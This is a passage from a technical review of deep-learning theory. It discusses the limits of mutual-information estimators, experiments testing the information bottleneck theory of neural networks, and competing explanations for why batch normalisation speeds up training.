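$$\ln \frac{e^{f(x_i,t_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} e^{f(x_i,t_j)}}$$

In InfoNCE, the correct match is also included in the sum in the denominator, so the fraction cannot exceed $K$, the number of candidates, and the estimate cannot exceed $\ln K$. With 256 candidates, the limit is about 5.5 nats. In a test on artificial time series, *ML-PWS* (2025) calculated a true value of about 10 nats, far above the highest estimate InfoNCE could give, and MINE diverged.

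Researchers who have used trained estimators on information planes disagree. Geiger compares three such studies. In one, compression appeared from the start of training, mainly in the deep layers. In another, it appeared at the end, mainly in the early layers. In the third, it appeared only when a penalty kept the weights small. The networks and data sets also differed, so the estimators may not fully explain the different results.

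Diffusion-based estimators, such as MINDE, borrow from the models that generate pictures by removing noise. They add noise to $X$ in gradually increasing amounts and train a network to estimate the score at each noise level $u$. The score gives the direction in which the probability density rises fastest, and how fast. The network learns one score, $s_u(x)$, without seeing $T$ and another, $s_u(x|t)$, with $T$ as an extra input. If $T$ carries no information about $X$, the two are identical. Otherwise, in the simplest version,

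$$I(X;T) \approx \frac{1}{2}\int_{u_0}^{u_1} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s_u(x|t)-s_u(x)\rVert^2\,du$$

The method assumes that the network learns both scores accurately. It also has to start from a small but nonzero noise level, $u_0$, so it never uses clean data. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) shows that this noise can remove much of the mutual information. Its example uses two Gaussian variables whose correlation is one billionth short of 1, which share 10.0 nats. Adding noise with one thousandth of the variance of $X$ reduces that to 3.5 nats. For a deterministic layer, a diffusion estimate therefore depends on the starting noise level, much as a kernel estimate depends on $\sigma$.

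### When the samples run out

Even when the true information is finite, a small sample can make an estimate very inaccurate. Suppose somebody tosses $D$ fair coins together 1,000 times and records the pattern of heads and tails each time. The true entropy of the pattern is $D$ bits. The usual "plug-in" estimate puts the observed frequency of each pattern into the entropy formula. Its maximum is $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits, which it reaches when all 1,000 recorded patterns are different. Twenty coins have over a million possible patterns, so hardly any of the 1,000 will repeat, and the estimate will be at or just below 9.97 bits although the true entropy is 20 bits.

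*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) simulated this with 1 to 20 fair or biased coins, averaging over 20 experiments. The estimates began to fall below the true values at about seven or eight coins, well before they reached the ceiling. With 12 fair coins, the average estimate was about 9.7 bits, so a layer whose information really fell from 20 bits to 12 would seem to lose only about a quarter of a bit. Too few samples can therefore hide real compression, which is a separate problem from the false compression that binning can create.

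The number of samples needed grows roughly as $k^2/\log^2 k$, where $k$ is the number of possible patterns. Nothnagel and Geiger use this rule to calculate that 10,000 samples are enough for about ten neurons with two possible outputs each. A layer of eight neurons that each store their output in 8 bits has $2^{64}$ possible patterns, or about 10¹⁹, and would need about 10³⁵ samples. A layer that uses only a few of its possible patterns would need far fewer samples, but nobody knows in advance whether a given layer does. The original experiment, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), avoided this problem by using every possible input, so only its choice of bins was in doubt.

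A better estimator cannot fully remove the difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that reports a lower bound on the mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that with $N$ samples, where $N$ is at least 50, the reported bound will be no more than $2\ln N + 5$ nats at least 96% of the time. This limit is about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million.

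McAllester and Stratos's proof compares two distributions. The first has very high entropy, with a long tail of rare outcomes. The second has the same common outcomes but replaces the tail with on the order of $N^2$ equally likely outcomes, where $N$ is the sample size. A sample from either distribution will probably not contain any rare outcome twice, so the two samples look alike. The second distribution has an entropy of only about $2\ln N$ nats, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a method that has to be right about both distributions cannot safely report more than that. This result contradicts an earlier theorem from the paper that introduced MINE, which guaranteed accurate estimates from a moderate number of samples. McAllester and Stratos identify an error in that theorem's proof.

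Under the theorem, a researcher who knows something about the distribution may still be able to prove a higher bound, and an estimator that offers no guarantee may still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without a guarantee. It fits one model to $X$ alone and another to $X$ given $Y$, then subtracts the second estimated entropy from the first. On Gaussian data with a true value of 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2, while MINE gave 34.6 and InfoNCE got no higher than 4.85. However, they had tuned every estimator using the true value, which researchers normally do not have. In the time-series test in *ML-PWS*, the same approach's closest estimate was 13 nats when the true value was 10, because the model of the data was too simple.

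### A benchmark and a protocol

Foresti and colleagues tested seven estimators on data with known mutual information and found "no universal winner". Nearest-neighbour methods did better than critic-based estimators on data with few dimensions, and needed much less computation. Critic-based estimators worked with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low, but their estimates could not reach high values. Diffusion estimators did best when the mutual information was high and the data had many dimensions, but they needed the most data.

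Even closely related methods could give very different results. One test used pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures that had only their class in common, with each picture summarised by 16 numbers. KSG, a nearest-neighbour method, was accurate to within 0.01 nats. WKL, another nearest-neighbour method, had errors as large as the true value, the same as if it had always returned zero. When each picture was summarised by 512 numbers, neither method finished within the time limit, while MINE was accurate to within 0.05 nats.

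The benchmark did not include MIST, a newer estimator from Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025). They trained a neural network on 625,000 artificial distributions with known mutual information, so that it could estimate the mutual information of a new sample directly and give a range of uncertainty. The ranges were reliable in their tests, even for kinds of distribution missing from the training set, but a real network's activations may not resemble any of these distributions.

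Users also need to know when an estimate has failed. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, offer a protocol for estimators that train a critic, such as InfoNCE. They train the critic on part of the data and track its estimate on the rest, which rises and then collapses as the critic overfits. They stop at the peak and use the training-data estimate from that point. They also enlarge the critic's summaries of each variable until the estimate stops rising. To correct for limited data, they split the data into two parts, then three, up to ten, and estimate the information in each part. If the average estimate changes along a straight line as the parts get smaller, they extrapolate the line to unlimited data and report the result with an error bar. If the line is not straight, they report that the estimation failed.

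In one trial, two variables shared 4 bits of mutual information, and each had 500 dimensions but depended on only 10 hidden factors. The protocol recovered almost exactly 4 bits from 256 samples. With 100 hidden factors, InfoNCE recovered only part of the 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples, and it did worse with 500 factors. The protocol therefore works only when a few underlying factors account for the dependence. Abdelaleem and colleagues also warn that if the critic is too simple or its training is unstable, the line can look straight even though the estimate is wrong. For a deterministic layer with continuous inputs, the true mutual information isn't finite, so the line can't converge to it.

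### What to check in a published estimate

A reader can check most of the following without retraining the network, though some need the authors' code or data.

- The noise should be part of the network itself if the authors claim that information was really lost. Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges that several studies added noise only to take the measurement.
- The curve should keep its shape over a wide range of bin widths or noise levels. If compression appears at only one setting, the authors need a reason for choosing it.
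- The estimate should be well below its ceiling, which is $\log_2 N$ for the plug-in estimate and the logarithm of the number of candidates for InfoNCE. A flat line near the ceiling is no evidence that the information stayed constant.
- The result should not change much when the authors use half of the data.
- Impossible values are a warning. A later layer should not have more information about the input than an earlier one, and the information about the label should be high enough to account for the network's accuracy. Shuffled pairs should score about zero. The entropy-difference method of McAllester and Stratos gave −2.4 bits for shuffled news articles, a small error beside the 120 bits it found for related ones.
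- The authors should have tried the estimator on artificial data with a known answer, about as many dimensions as the real activations, and a similar amount of information.
- Two studies that disagree about compression should have used the same estimator with the same settings. Otherwise, as Geiger points out, they may have plotted different quantities under the same axis labels.

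## Testing the information bottleneck on networks where information is finite

If a network adds noise to its own activations, or if its neurons can take only a few values, the mutual information between the input and a layer is finite and can actually fall during training. Several teams experimented on such networks after studies of ordinary networks had produced many information planes but very little agreement.

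### Twenty studies that disagree

Geiger's survey lists twenty studies. It marks whether each one saw compression, and whether its authors argued for or against a causal link between compression and generalisation. Six saw compression, five did not, and nine got mixed results. Two argued for the link, six argued against it, one made claims of both kinds, and eleven made no claim. The table below sorts the same twenty studies in three ways. (A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture.)

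| Studies sorted by | Number | Compression | No compression | Mixed | For the link | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | | | | | | |
| Fully connected only | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Some or all convolutional | 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Binary neurons | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Activation function** | | | | | | |
| Levels off at both ends | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
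| ReLU or similar | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these kinds | 11 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Other or not stated | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Estimator** | | | | | | |
| Binning or kernel density | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained estimators and related bounds | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other methods | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

We cannot isolate the effect of the activation function by counting the studies in the table, because the architecture and estimator change along with it. ReLU networks appear to compress more reliably than tanh networks in the table, but Saxe and colleagues found the opposite when they changed only the activation function. The two ReLU-only studies that saw compression used large image networks and trained estimators, so their results may have had nothing to do with the activation function.

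Three of the studies come close to a controlled comparison, since each used a ReLU network trained on MNIST, with one wide layer of about 1,000 neurons followed by three layers of 20. Saxe and colleagues saw no compression in the hidden layers. Noshad, Zeng and Hero saw compression when they used a random hash function to assign activations to bins. Wickstrøm and colleagues also saw it, using an estimator based on similarities between pairs of examples. The choice of estimator is the most likely cause of the disagreement, although Noshad's team also used a different optimiser.

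Regularisation is a fourth difference, which the table leaves out. Geiger counts Kirsch, Lyle and Gal among those who saw compression, but the compression seemed to vanish when they switched off their penalties on the size and spread of the activations. Elad and colleagues saw compression only with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In one study, even the random starting weights affected the result, determining whether a layer's estimated information only rose, rose and then fell, fell and then rose, or stayed the same.

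### Noise that belongs to the network

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues added a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron. Later layers receive only the noisy outputs, so the network has trouble distinguishing inputs that give nearly the same activations. A little noise barely affected accuracy. Over eight seeds, an image network without noise misclassified an average of 50 handwritten digits out of 10,000, and one with noise of standard deviation 0.1 misclassified 51. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors rose to 2,200.

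A single noisy tanh neuron shows how such a network loses information. Its possible inputs are −3, −1 and 1 from one class and 3 from the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs coincide and the neuron carries no information. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and once all four are distinct the neuron carries 2 bits. The outputs for −3, −1 and 1 then pile up near −1, where tanh levels off. When the noise hides their remaining differences, the neuron carries only the 0.81 bits that identify the class. Goldfeld and colleagues trained this neuron with plain gradient descent, so its compression did not depend on random batches.

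The same thing happened in a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network. Information in the layer of three neurons rose until epoch 28 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and began to fall around epoch 80, as strings from the same class gathered in clusters. Compression followed clustering in every network examined closely, but only when the noise was small. Large noise blurs neighbouring points together from the start, so tighter clusters don't reduce the information any further.

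Goldfeld and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the tanh neurons from levelling off. Apart from small early fluctuations, the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the original network, the loss on test data began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing, but with the penalty it never rose. This tests the performance claim more directly than swapping tanh for ReLU, because the activation function stays the same. However, the penalty also constrains the weights, which may improve generalisation by itself. The experiment therefore shows that this network could generalise without compressing, but not that compression had been harming it.

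Clusters can also form without activation functions that level off. A linear version of the network lost information because it projected the strings into fewer dimensions, where they bunched together. A tiny network with leaky ReLU, which never levels off, also lost information. The full-sized ReLU network hardly compressed. Its neurons sent many inputs to zero, but the positive activations kept spreading out, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

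### Exact answers from coarse arithmetic

In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen made the information finite without adding noise by rounding every activation to one of 256 levels during training. No layer received the unrounded values. For the 2017 task, they could feed in all 4,096 strings and calculate the information exactly, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's objection that the ReLU results relied on poor estimates cannot apply.

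The averages over 50 runs partly supported each side. With tanh, the output layer and the last hidden layer compressed, while the earlier hidden layers barely changed. With ReLU, only the output layer compressed. The 2017 plots had shown compression in more layers. Lorenzen and colleagues got similar plots when they allowed only 16 levels, but those networks fitted the data less well. They infer that coarse binning leaves out information that a network needs.

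They also trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits. A network whose layers narrowed to two neurons showed small compression phases, so compression can occur with ReLU, but its accuracy reached only about 90%. Wider networks passed 95%, and nearly all their layers kept the maximum possible information throughout training, with nearly every picture in the data set still producing a distinct pattern of activity. However, the calculation is exact only for that set of pictures and gives little indication of how much information the layers would lose over all possible digits.

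### Shrinking the data before measuring

In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) tried to measure a more realistic network, with three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and a little noise after each. They reduced both the digit images and each layer's activations to four numbers. For the images they used an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise data and then rebuild it. For the activations they kept the four directions that varied most. This left few enough dimensions for WKL, a nearest-neighbour estimator.

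A summary preserves mutual information if it can be reversed or if it discards only independent noise. But Butakov and colleagues also prove that a linear summary can be the best possible one for rebuilding the data and still lose all of the mutual information, because the details that contribute least to the picture may be the most informative about the other variable. Earlier work estimated that the digits vary in 12 or 13 independent ways, so a four-number summary must lose some detail. WKL was accurate in Butakov and colleagues' tests on artificial pictures, but it later failed on CIFAR-10 pictures in the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues.

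The resulting information planes had no clear, large compression phase. Layers went through several smaller rises and falls, and the number varied by layer. The first fall came just as the loss began to drop faster. In the 2017 account, compression is instead a slow process that follows fitting. This is limited evidence, from one network and one set of summaries, but it does not support that order of events.

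### 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger ran the largest of these experiments in May 2026. Their networks were binary: a hidden neuron outputs 1 if its summed input is positive and 0 otherwise. A layer of ten such neurons has 1,024 possible patterns and can carry at most 10 bits. Because the networks are deterministic, a layer's information about the input is the entropy of its patterns. The convolutional layers in some of the networks were not binary, and Nothnagel and Geiger did not measure them.

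Gradient descent can't train a binary network directly, because a step from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore calculated gradients as if the slope were 1 for summed inputs between −1 and 1, and 0 outside that range. They trained networks on the 2017 strings, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They ran each of 125 settings three times, for 3,000 epochs per run, which gave 375 networks. The settings differed in architecture, layer width and strength of weight decay.

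They summarised each layer's curve with a compression factor:

$$\varrho = \frac{\hat I_{\max} - \bar I_{50}}{\hat I_{\max}}$$

Here $\hat I_{\max}$ is the highest estimate during training, and $\bar I_{50}$ is the average over the last 50 epochs. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and finishes at 6 has a factor of 25%. Every group of experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority the factor was at least 25%. Stronger weight decay tended to increase it, more clearly on the strings and CIFAR-10 than on the other two data sets. In one MNIST network that classified 96.8% of digits correctly, the estimate for the last hidden layer finished just above $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer was using roughly one pattern per digit.

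This is good evidence that compression is common in small binary networks, but weaker evidence for the two phases. The factor is positive whenever a layer finishes below its peak, even if its information is rising again at the end. In all the networks whose curves Nothnagel and Geiger discuss in detail, the peak came in the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. They suggest this is because random starting weights give a binary layer random patterns, which have high entropy. In an ordinary network, small starting weights put the activations into a few bins, so the initial rise in the 2017 plots may be largely a result of the binning. In a CIFAR-10 network that reached only 53.3% accuracy, compression came early, and information about the label increased more slowly than information about the input fell.

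To test the performance claim, they ranked the networks in each group twice, by how much information a layer retained at the end of training and by accuracy on held-out data, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. If compression helps, the correlation should be negative. The table gives the results for the last hidden layer of the image networks.

| Architecture | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
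|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 | −0.76 | −0.36 | |
| LeNet5 (convolutional) | −0.57 | −0.29* | −0.64 |
| LeNet5 with smaller final layers | | | −0.26* |
| LeNet5 with varying final layers | | | +0.49 |
| Layers of 50, 10 and 10 | +0.38 | +0.77 | |
| Bottleneck (one narrow layer of varying width) | +0.68 | +0.86 | |
| Hourglass (narrow in the middle, then wider) | +0.78 | +0.60 | |

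\* Not statistically significant.

Nothnagel and Geiger report 19 correlations, including those for the strings and the earlier layers. Twelve are significantly positive, four are significantly negative, and three are not significant. The 19 are not independent, since some come from different layers of the same networks. The sign depends more on the architecture than on the data. Wherever two or three image data sets were used with the same architecture, their correlations for the last hidden layer all have the same sign.

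Some of the positive correlations arise because the bottleneck and hourglass groups include networks with a layer of only two neurons. Such a layer has four possible patterns, too few to keep ten classes apart, so those networks must lose both information and accuracy. Eight correlations remain significantly positive when these two architectures are excluded.

Weight decay makes the remaining results harder to interpret. In the FashionMNIST networks with layers of 50, 10 and 10 neurons, moderate weight decay raised both retained information and accuracy, and strong weight decay lowered both, so the two were positively correlated. In the MNIST networks that start with 1,024 neurons, stronger weight decay lowered accuracy but raised retained information. This correlation is negative, but the more compressed networks were simply the ones with less weight decay. Nothnagel and Geiger could not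 explain why penalizing the weights would increase information. They point out that a layer can compress by discarding irrelevant details or by discarding information the task needs, as in an underfitted network, two cases the compression factor cannot distinguish.

The plug-in estimate is also reliable only for narrow layers, so they measured layers of about ten neurons and left out the wider ones in the same networks. For the strings, they had only about 800 held-out examples. By their own rule, that is enough for a layer of seven neurons, but two of the 19 correlations come from layers of eight and ten. They did not change compression directly, so neither the positive nor the negative correlations establish a cause. The correlations do show that low information at the end of training is a poor general guide to how well a network will do.

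### A repaired theory and a different measurement

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, try to repair the theory by measuring synergy, the information that several inputs give only in combination. Suppose two fair coins determine a label that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone says anything about the label, but together they determine it. For $N$ inputs, Westphal and colleagues define synergy as

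$$\mathrm{Syn}(X \to Y) = I(X;Y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(I(X^{-i};Y) + I(X^i;Y)\right)$$

where $X^i$ is one input and $X^{-i}$ is all the others. For the two coins this gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the label were simply the first coin, it would give 1 − 1 = 0.

Westphal and colleagues' new objective replaces a layer's information about the input with a quantity based on how synergistically the input features combine to give correct answers. It leads to two predictions that the original theory did not make. The first is that compression should appear whatever the activation function. They report that their measure fell during training with tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and swish, while the original measure fell only with tanh. The second is that networks with more synergy should generalise better. They trained image networks of eight depths, from 20 to 110 layers, on randomly cropped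 and flipped CIFAR-10 pictures, and measured how far the outputs depended on the combination of picture and alteration. Networks that scored higher tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.79.

Westphal and colleagues also report that the measure tracks how vulnerable networks are to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause errors. These results make synergy worth testing further, but they do not vindicate the 2017 claims. A fall in the new quantity does not mean that a layer has lost information about its input. They still estimate information by binning, which they justify as a way to follow trends with little computation. Depth also affects much besides synergy, so interpreting the correlation requires an experiment that raises synergy while holding depth fixed. Their argument that synergy helps generalisation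 also relies partly on the earlier claim that keeping less information about the input helps generalisation.

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (October 2026) measured recoverability instead of mutual information. Recoverability is how well a simple linear decoder can use a convolutional layer's output to reconstruct the small patches the layer reads. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Measuring it takes little enough computation to be practical for full-sized image classifiers, and they tested nine that other people had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In seven of them, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel.

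Much of this loss, which resembles the layer-by-layer loss Tishby expected, occurs without training. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and fed it the same patches. Across 13 networks (the original nine and four trained on smaller pictures), the trained layers scored lower on average than the random ones in ten and higher in three. The average differences ranged from −0.10 to +0.04, and several were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which is within the uncertainty from the choice of decoder. The number of independent directions in which the patches varied, relative to the layer's number of outputs, predicted the score better than whether the weights were trained. The score measures how much of its own input a layer preserves in an easily decoded form, and Spiridonov and colleagues do not present it as an estimate of mutual information. Because they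 compared trained weights with random ones and did not follow the networks through training, their results cannot confirm or rule out a compression phase.

### Where the three claims stand

The phenomenon claim is true of some networks. Small noisy, rounded and binary networks do lose information, so the 2017 observation was not purely an artefact of binning. But fitting followed by compression is not a general pattern. It depends on the activation function, the layer and the regularisation, and no one has measured mutual information reliably enough in the wide layers of large networks to say whether it happens there.

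The performance claim has failed as a general explanation. Networks can generalise well without compressing, and among the binary networks, retaining more information was associated with higher accuracy more often than with lower accuracy. Compression may still help in particular cases. Geiger mentions studies in which compression of the output layer accompanied good generalisation. He finds this plausible because a classifier's outputs settle into fewer patterns as it becomes more confident.

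The mechanism claim is the weakest, because compression also occurs without random batches. The batches may still affect how much compression occurs, but one study that Geiger cites doesn't show this. In it, SGD compressed the output layer more than Adam, another common optimiser, did. Both use random batches, so the difference must come from something else in the update rule.

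## Batch normalisation: an explanation accepted before it was tested

Researchers broadly agree that batch normalisation works, but they dispute why. In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Google researchers Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it as a way to train deep networks faster and offered an explanation of why it worked. By 2018 most deep learning models used the method by default, and the explanation had spread with it. When another team tested the explanation directly that year, it did badly.

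### What the method computes

Batch normalisation acts on the sum that goes into a neuron's activation function. SGD processes a batch of examples at each step, so every neuron has one sum per example. The method subtracts the batch's mean $\mu$ from each sum $x_i$ and divides by the batch's standard deviation $\sigma$. It then rescales the result:

$$\hat x_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat x_i + \beta$$

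Each neuron has its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which training adjusts along with the weights.

Suppose a batch of four bananas gives a neuron the sums 1, 1, 5 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 3$ the neuron gets its original sums back, so the network can still use them if they work best. If all the neuron's incoming weights double, the sums become 2, 2, 10 and 10, but the normalised values stay the same. A training step that makes the weights too large therefore does much less damage than it would without normalisation.

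During training, the network's output for one banana depends on the other three in its batch. After training, the network uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for each neuron, so its output for a banana no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

### A large speed-up and a thin explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on Inception, an image classifier with 13.6 million weights, using ImageNet photographs.

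| Version of Inception | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalisation, 5 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Batch normalisation, 30 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Batch normalisation alone cut the number of steps by more than half. The 14-fold speed-up that Ioffe and Szegedy report also required a higher learning rate, weaker regularisation and several smaller changes. But the original network could not use that learning rate, because its weights grew until they overflowed the computer's arithmetic. These results are good evidence that batch normalisation speeds up training.

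The original explanation was that batch normalisation reduces "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of a network's activations as its weights change. When a training step changes the earlier layers, the later ones receive inputs with a different distribution and have to readjust. The shift can also push the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs into the flat parts of a sigmoid, an activation function that levels off at 0 and 1. The slope there is close to zero, so learning stalls. Fixing the mean and standard deviation of these sums should prevent much of this.

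The direct evidence for the explanation came from one small network trained on MNIST, with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons each. Ioffe and Szegedy plotted the distribution of inputs to one typical neuron during training. It shifted a lot without batch normalisation and was much more stable with it. The normalised network also learned faster, but the experiment does not show that the stability was the cause.

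They also report having "verified that the reduction in internal covariate shift" makes deep sigmoid networks trainable. The experiment behind this compared Inception with and without batch normalisation, but adding batch normalisation changes much more than the shift. They only conjectured that the method helps gradients keep their size as they pass back through the layers, and left that for further study.

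### Too loose to be true or false

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) used internal covariate shift as their first example of speculation presented as explanation. They point out that Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the change in a distribution. A neuron's distribution can change shape while its mean and standard deviation stay the same, which counts as a shift by some measures but not by others. The claim that batch normalisation reduces the shift is therefore neither true nor false until a measure is chosen.

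Lipton and Steinhardt also object to the name. In statistics, covariate shift means that the distribution of the inputs changes while the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. For a hidden layer, that relationship can change during training. If a training step flips the sign of a weight in an earlier layer, a high activation that used to indicate a ripe banana may now indicate an unripe one.

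Other researchers soon repeated the explanation as fact. Lipton and Steinhardt quote one later paper that calls the problem "well-known". *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and proposes a new way to remove it. Lipton and Steinhardt accept speculation if authors label it, and they list examples of unlabelled speculation in Steinhardt's own papers. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a method of randomly switching off neurons during training, for confining its comparison with sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation".

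### Putting the shift back

If batch normalisation works by keeping activations stable, making them unstable again should remove the benefit. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a VGG network, a standard convolutional design, trained on CIFAR-10 for 15,000 steps. With batch normalisation, the network trained much faster and reached 83% test accuracy, compared with 80% without it.

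They then trained a third version with noise added after every normalisation layer. At each training step, they drew a new scale between 1 and 1.25 and a new offset between −0.5 and 0.5 for each neuron, and applied them to its activations with slight variation between examples. The noise therefore moved a neuron's average by up to half a standard deviation, in a direction that varied between steps. The noisy network's activations were less stable than those of the network without batch normalisation, yet it trained almost as fast as the ordinary normalised one.

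When they added the same noise to the network without batch normalisation, it did not train at all. So unstable activations can do harm, and batch normalisation may help a network withstand them, perhaps because each normalisation layer removes some of the noise from earlier layers. This differs from Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation that the method works by making the activations stable.

Santurkar and colleagues also checked whether batch normalisation reduces the shift in the first place. In the VGG network, the activations were only marginally more stable with it than without it. They then tried a definition closer to the idea that later layers have to readjust. For layer $i$, they calculated the gradient $G_i$ on a batch, updated only the earlier layers, and calculated the gradient again on the same batch to get $G_i'$. The shift is the size of the difference:

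$$\lVert G_i - G_i' \rVert$$

By this measure, the normalised VGG network had about as much shift as the ordinary one, or more. The difference was larger in a 25-layer linear network trained on artificial data with full-batch gradient descent. Without batch normalisation, the two gradients were nearly identical throughout training, and with it they were almost uncorrelated, but the normalised network trained far better. A defender of the original explanation could propose another measure of shift, but would still have to account for the noise experiment.

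Another experiment replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. The distributions shifted more with these variants than with no normalisation, but the networks still trained about as well as with batch normalisation. In the linear network, the version with the average absolute value did better than batch normalisation.

### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its slopes change less between nearby settings of the weights. A gradient is accurate only at the point where the computer calculates it. In the banana network, a learning rate of 0.3 made the loss rise because the slope changed sign partway through the step. If the slopes change more slowly, larger steps are safe.

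To measure smoothness, they paused at points during training and took trial steps of various lengths along the gradient. In the VGG network with batch normalisation, the loss varied less along these steps than in the network without it, and the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less, especially early in training. The variants that normalised by other measures of size also smoothed the loss.

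They supported these measurements with theorems. One of them compares two networks with the same weights, one of which has an added normalisation layer. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss with respect to a neuron's sum for example $i$ in the ordinary network, and $m$ the number of examples in the batch. In the normalised network, the squared size of the corresponding gradient is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\sum_i g_i^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i g_i\hat x_i\Big)^2\right)$$

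The two terms are subtracted because the loss has no slope in two directions. Adding the same amount to every sum in the batch does not change the normalised values, and neither does multiplying every sum's distance from the mean by the same factor.

For the four bananas, suppose the slopes are 1, 2, 3 and 2, and $\gamma$ is 1. The squares add up to 18. Subtracting the two terms, 16 and 1, leaves 1, and dividing by the variance of 4 gives 0.25, so the squared gradient falls from 18 to 0.25. But if the sums had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 2, the result would be 100, and the normalised network would have the steeper loss. Santurkar and colleagues reply that the standard deviations tend to be large in practice. The proof also assumes that the later layers pass back the same gradient in both networks, so it applies to a single moment in training, not a whole run.

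The evidence for the smoothness explanation is weaker than the evidence against the shift explanation. Santurkar and colleagues found that smoothness and speed went together, but a third factor could cause both. They did not make a normalised network's loss rough again to see whether training slowed down. They also left out residual networks, whose shortcuts carry a layer's input past it unchanged, because the shortcuts seem to provide several of the same benefits as normalisation. They say that preliminary experiments on other architectures gave similar results.

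*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) gives a reason to doubt the smoothness account. Under full-batch gradient descent, sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the current weights, tends to rise to a level set by the learning rate and stay there. This also happened in a small convolutional network with batch normalisation, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, so batch normalisation did not seem to make the loss smoother during training at a given learning rate. The VGG experiment used SGD and a different network, so both results may be correct in their own settings.

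One of the theorems wrongly stated that batch normalisation puts the best weights closer to the starting weights. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, refute it with one linear neuron and three training examples. Without batch normalisation, the best weights are 1 and 3. If training starts there, the distance to the best weights is zero, and the theorem implies that it must also be zero with batch normalisation. But the normalised neuron does best when its weights are in the ratio 5 to 3, and the nearest such pair is about 2.1 away. The counterexample does not affect the theorems about smoothness.

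### Other explanations since then

*Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) says that researchers still have no consensus on how batch normalisation speeds up training or improves generalisation. It cites experiments in which, without batch normalisation, a few activations in the deeper layers grew uncontrollably large. Santurkar and colleagues mention another proposal, that the method separates the length of a neuron's weight vector from its direction. Kohler and colleagues proved in 2018 that adjusting the two separately speeds up training in some simple cases.

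Two newer papers focus on the mean. *Linearly Constrained Weights* (2024) argues that batch normalisation reduces "activation shift", the tendency of a neuron's sums to have a nonzero average. Unlike internal covariate shift, which is a change over time, this offset can exist at a single moment.

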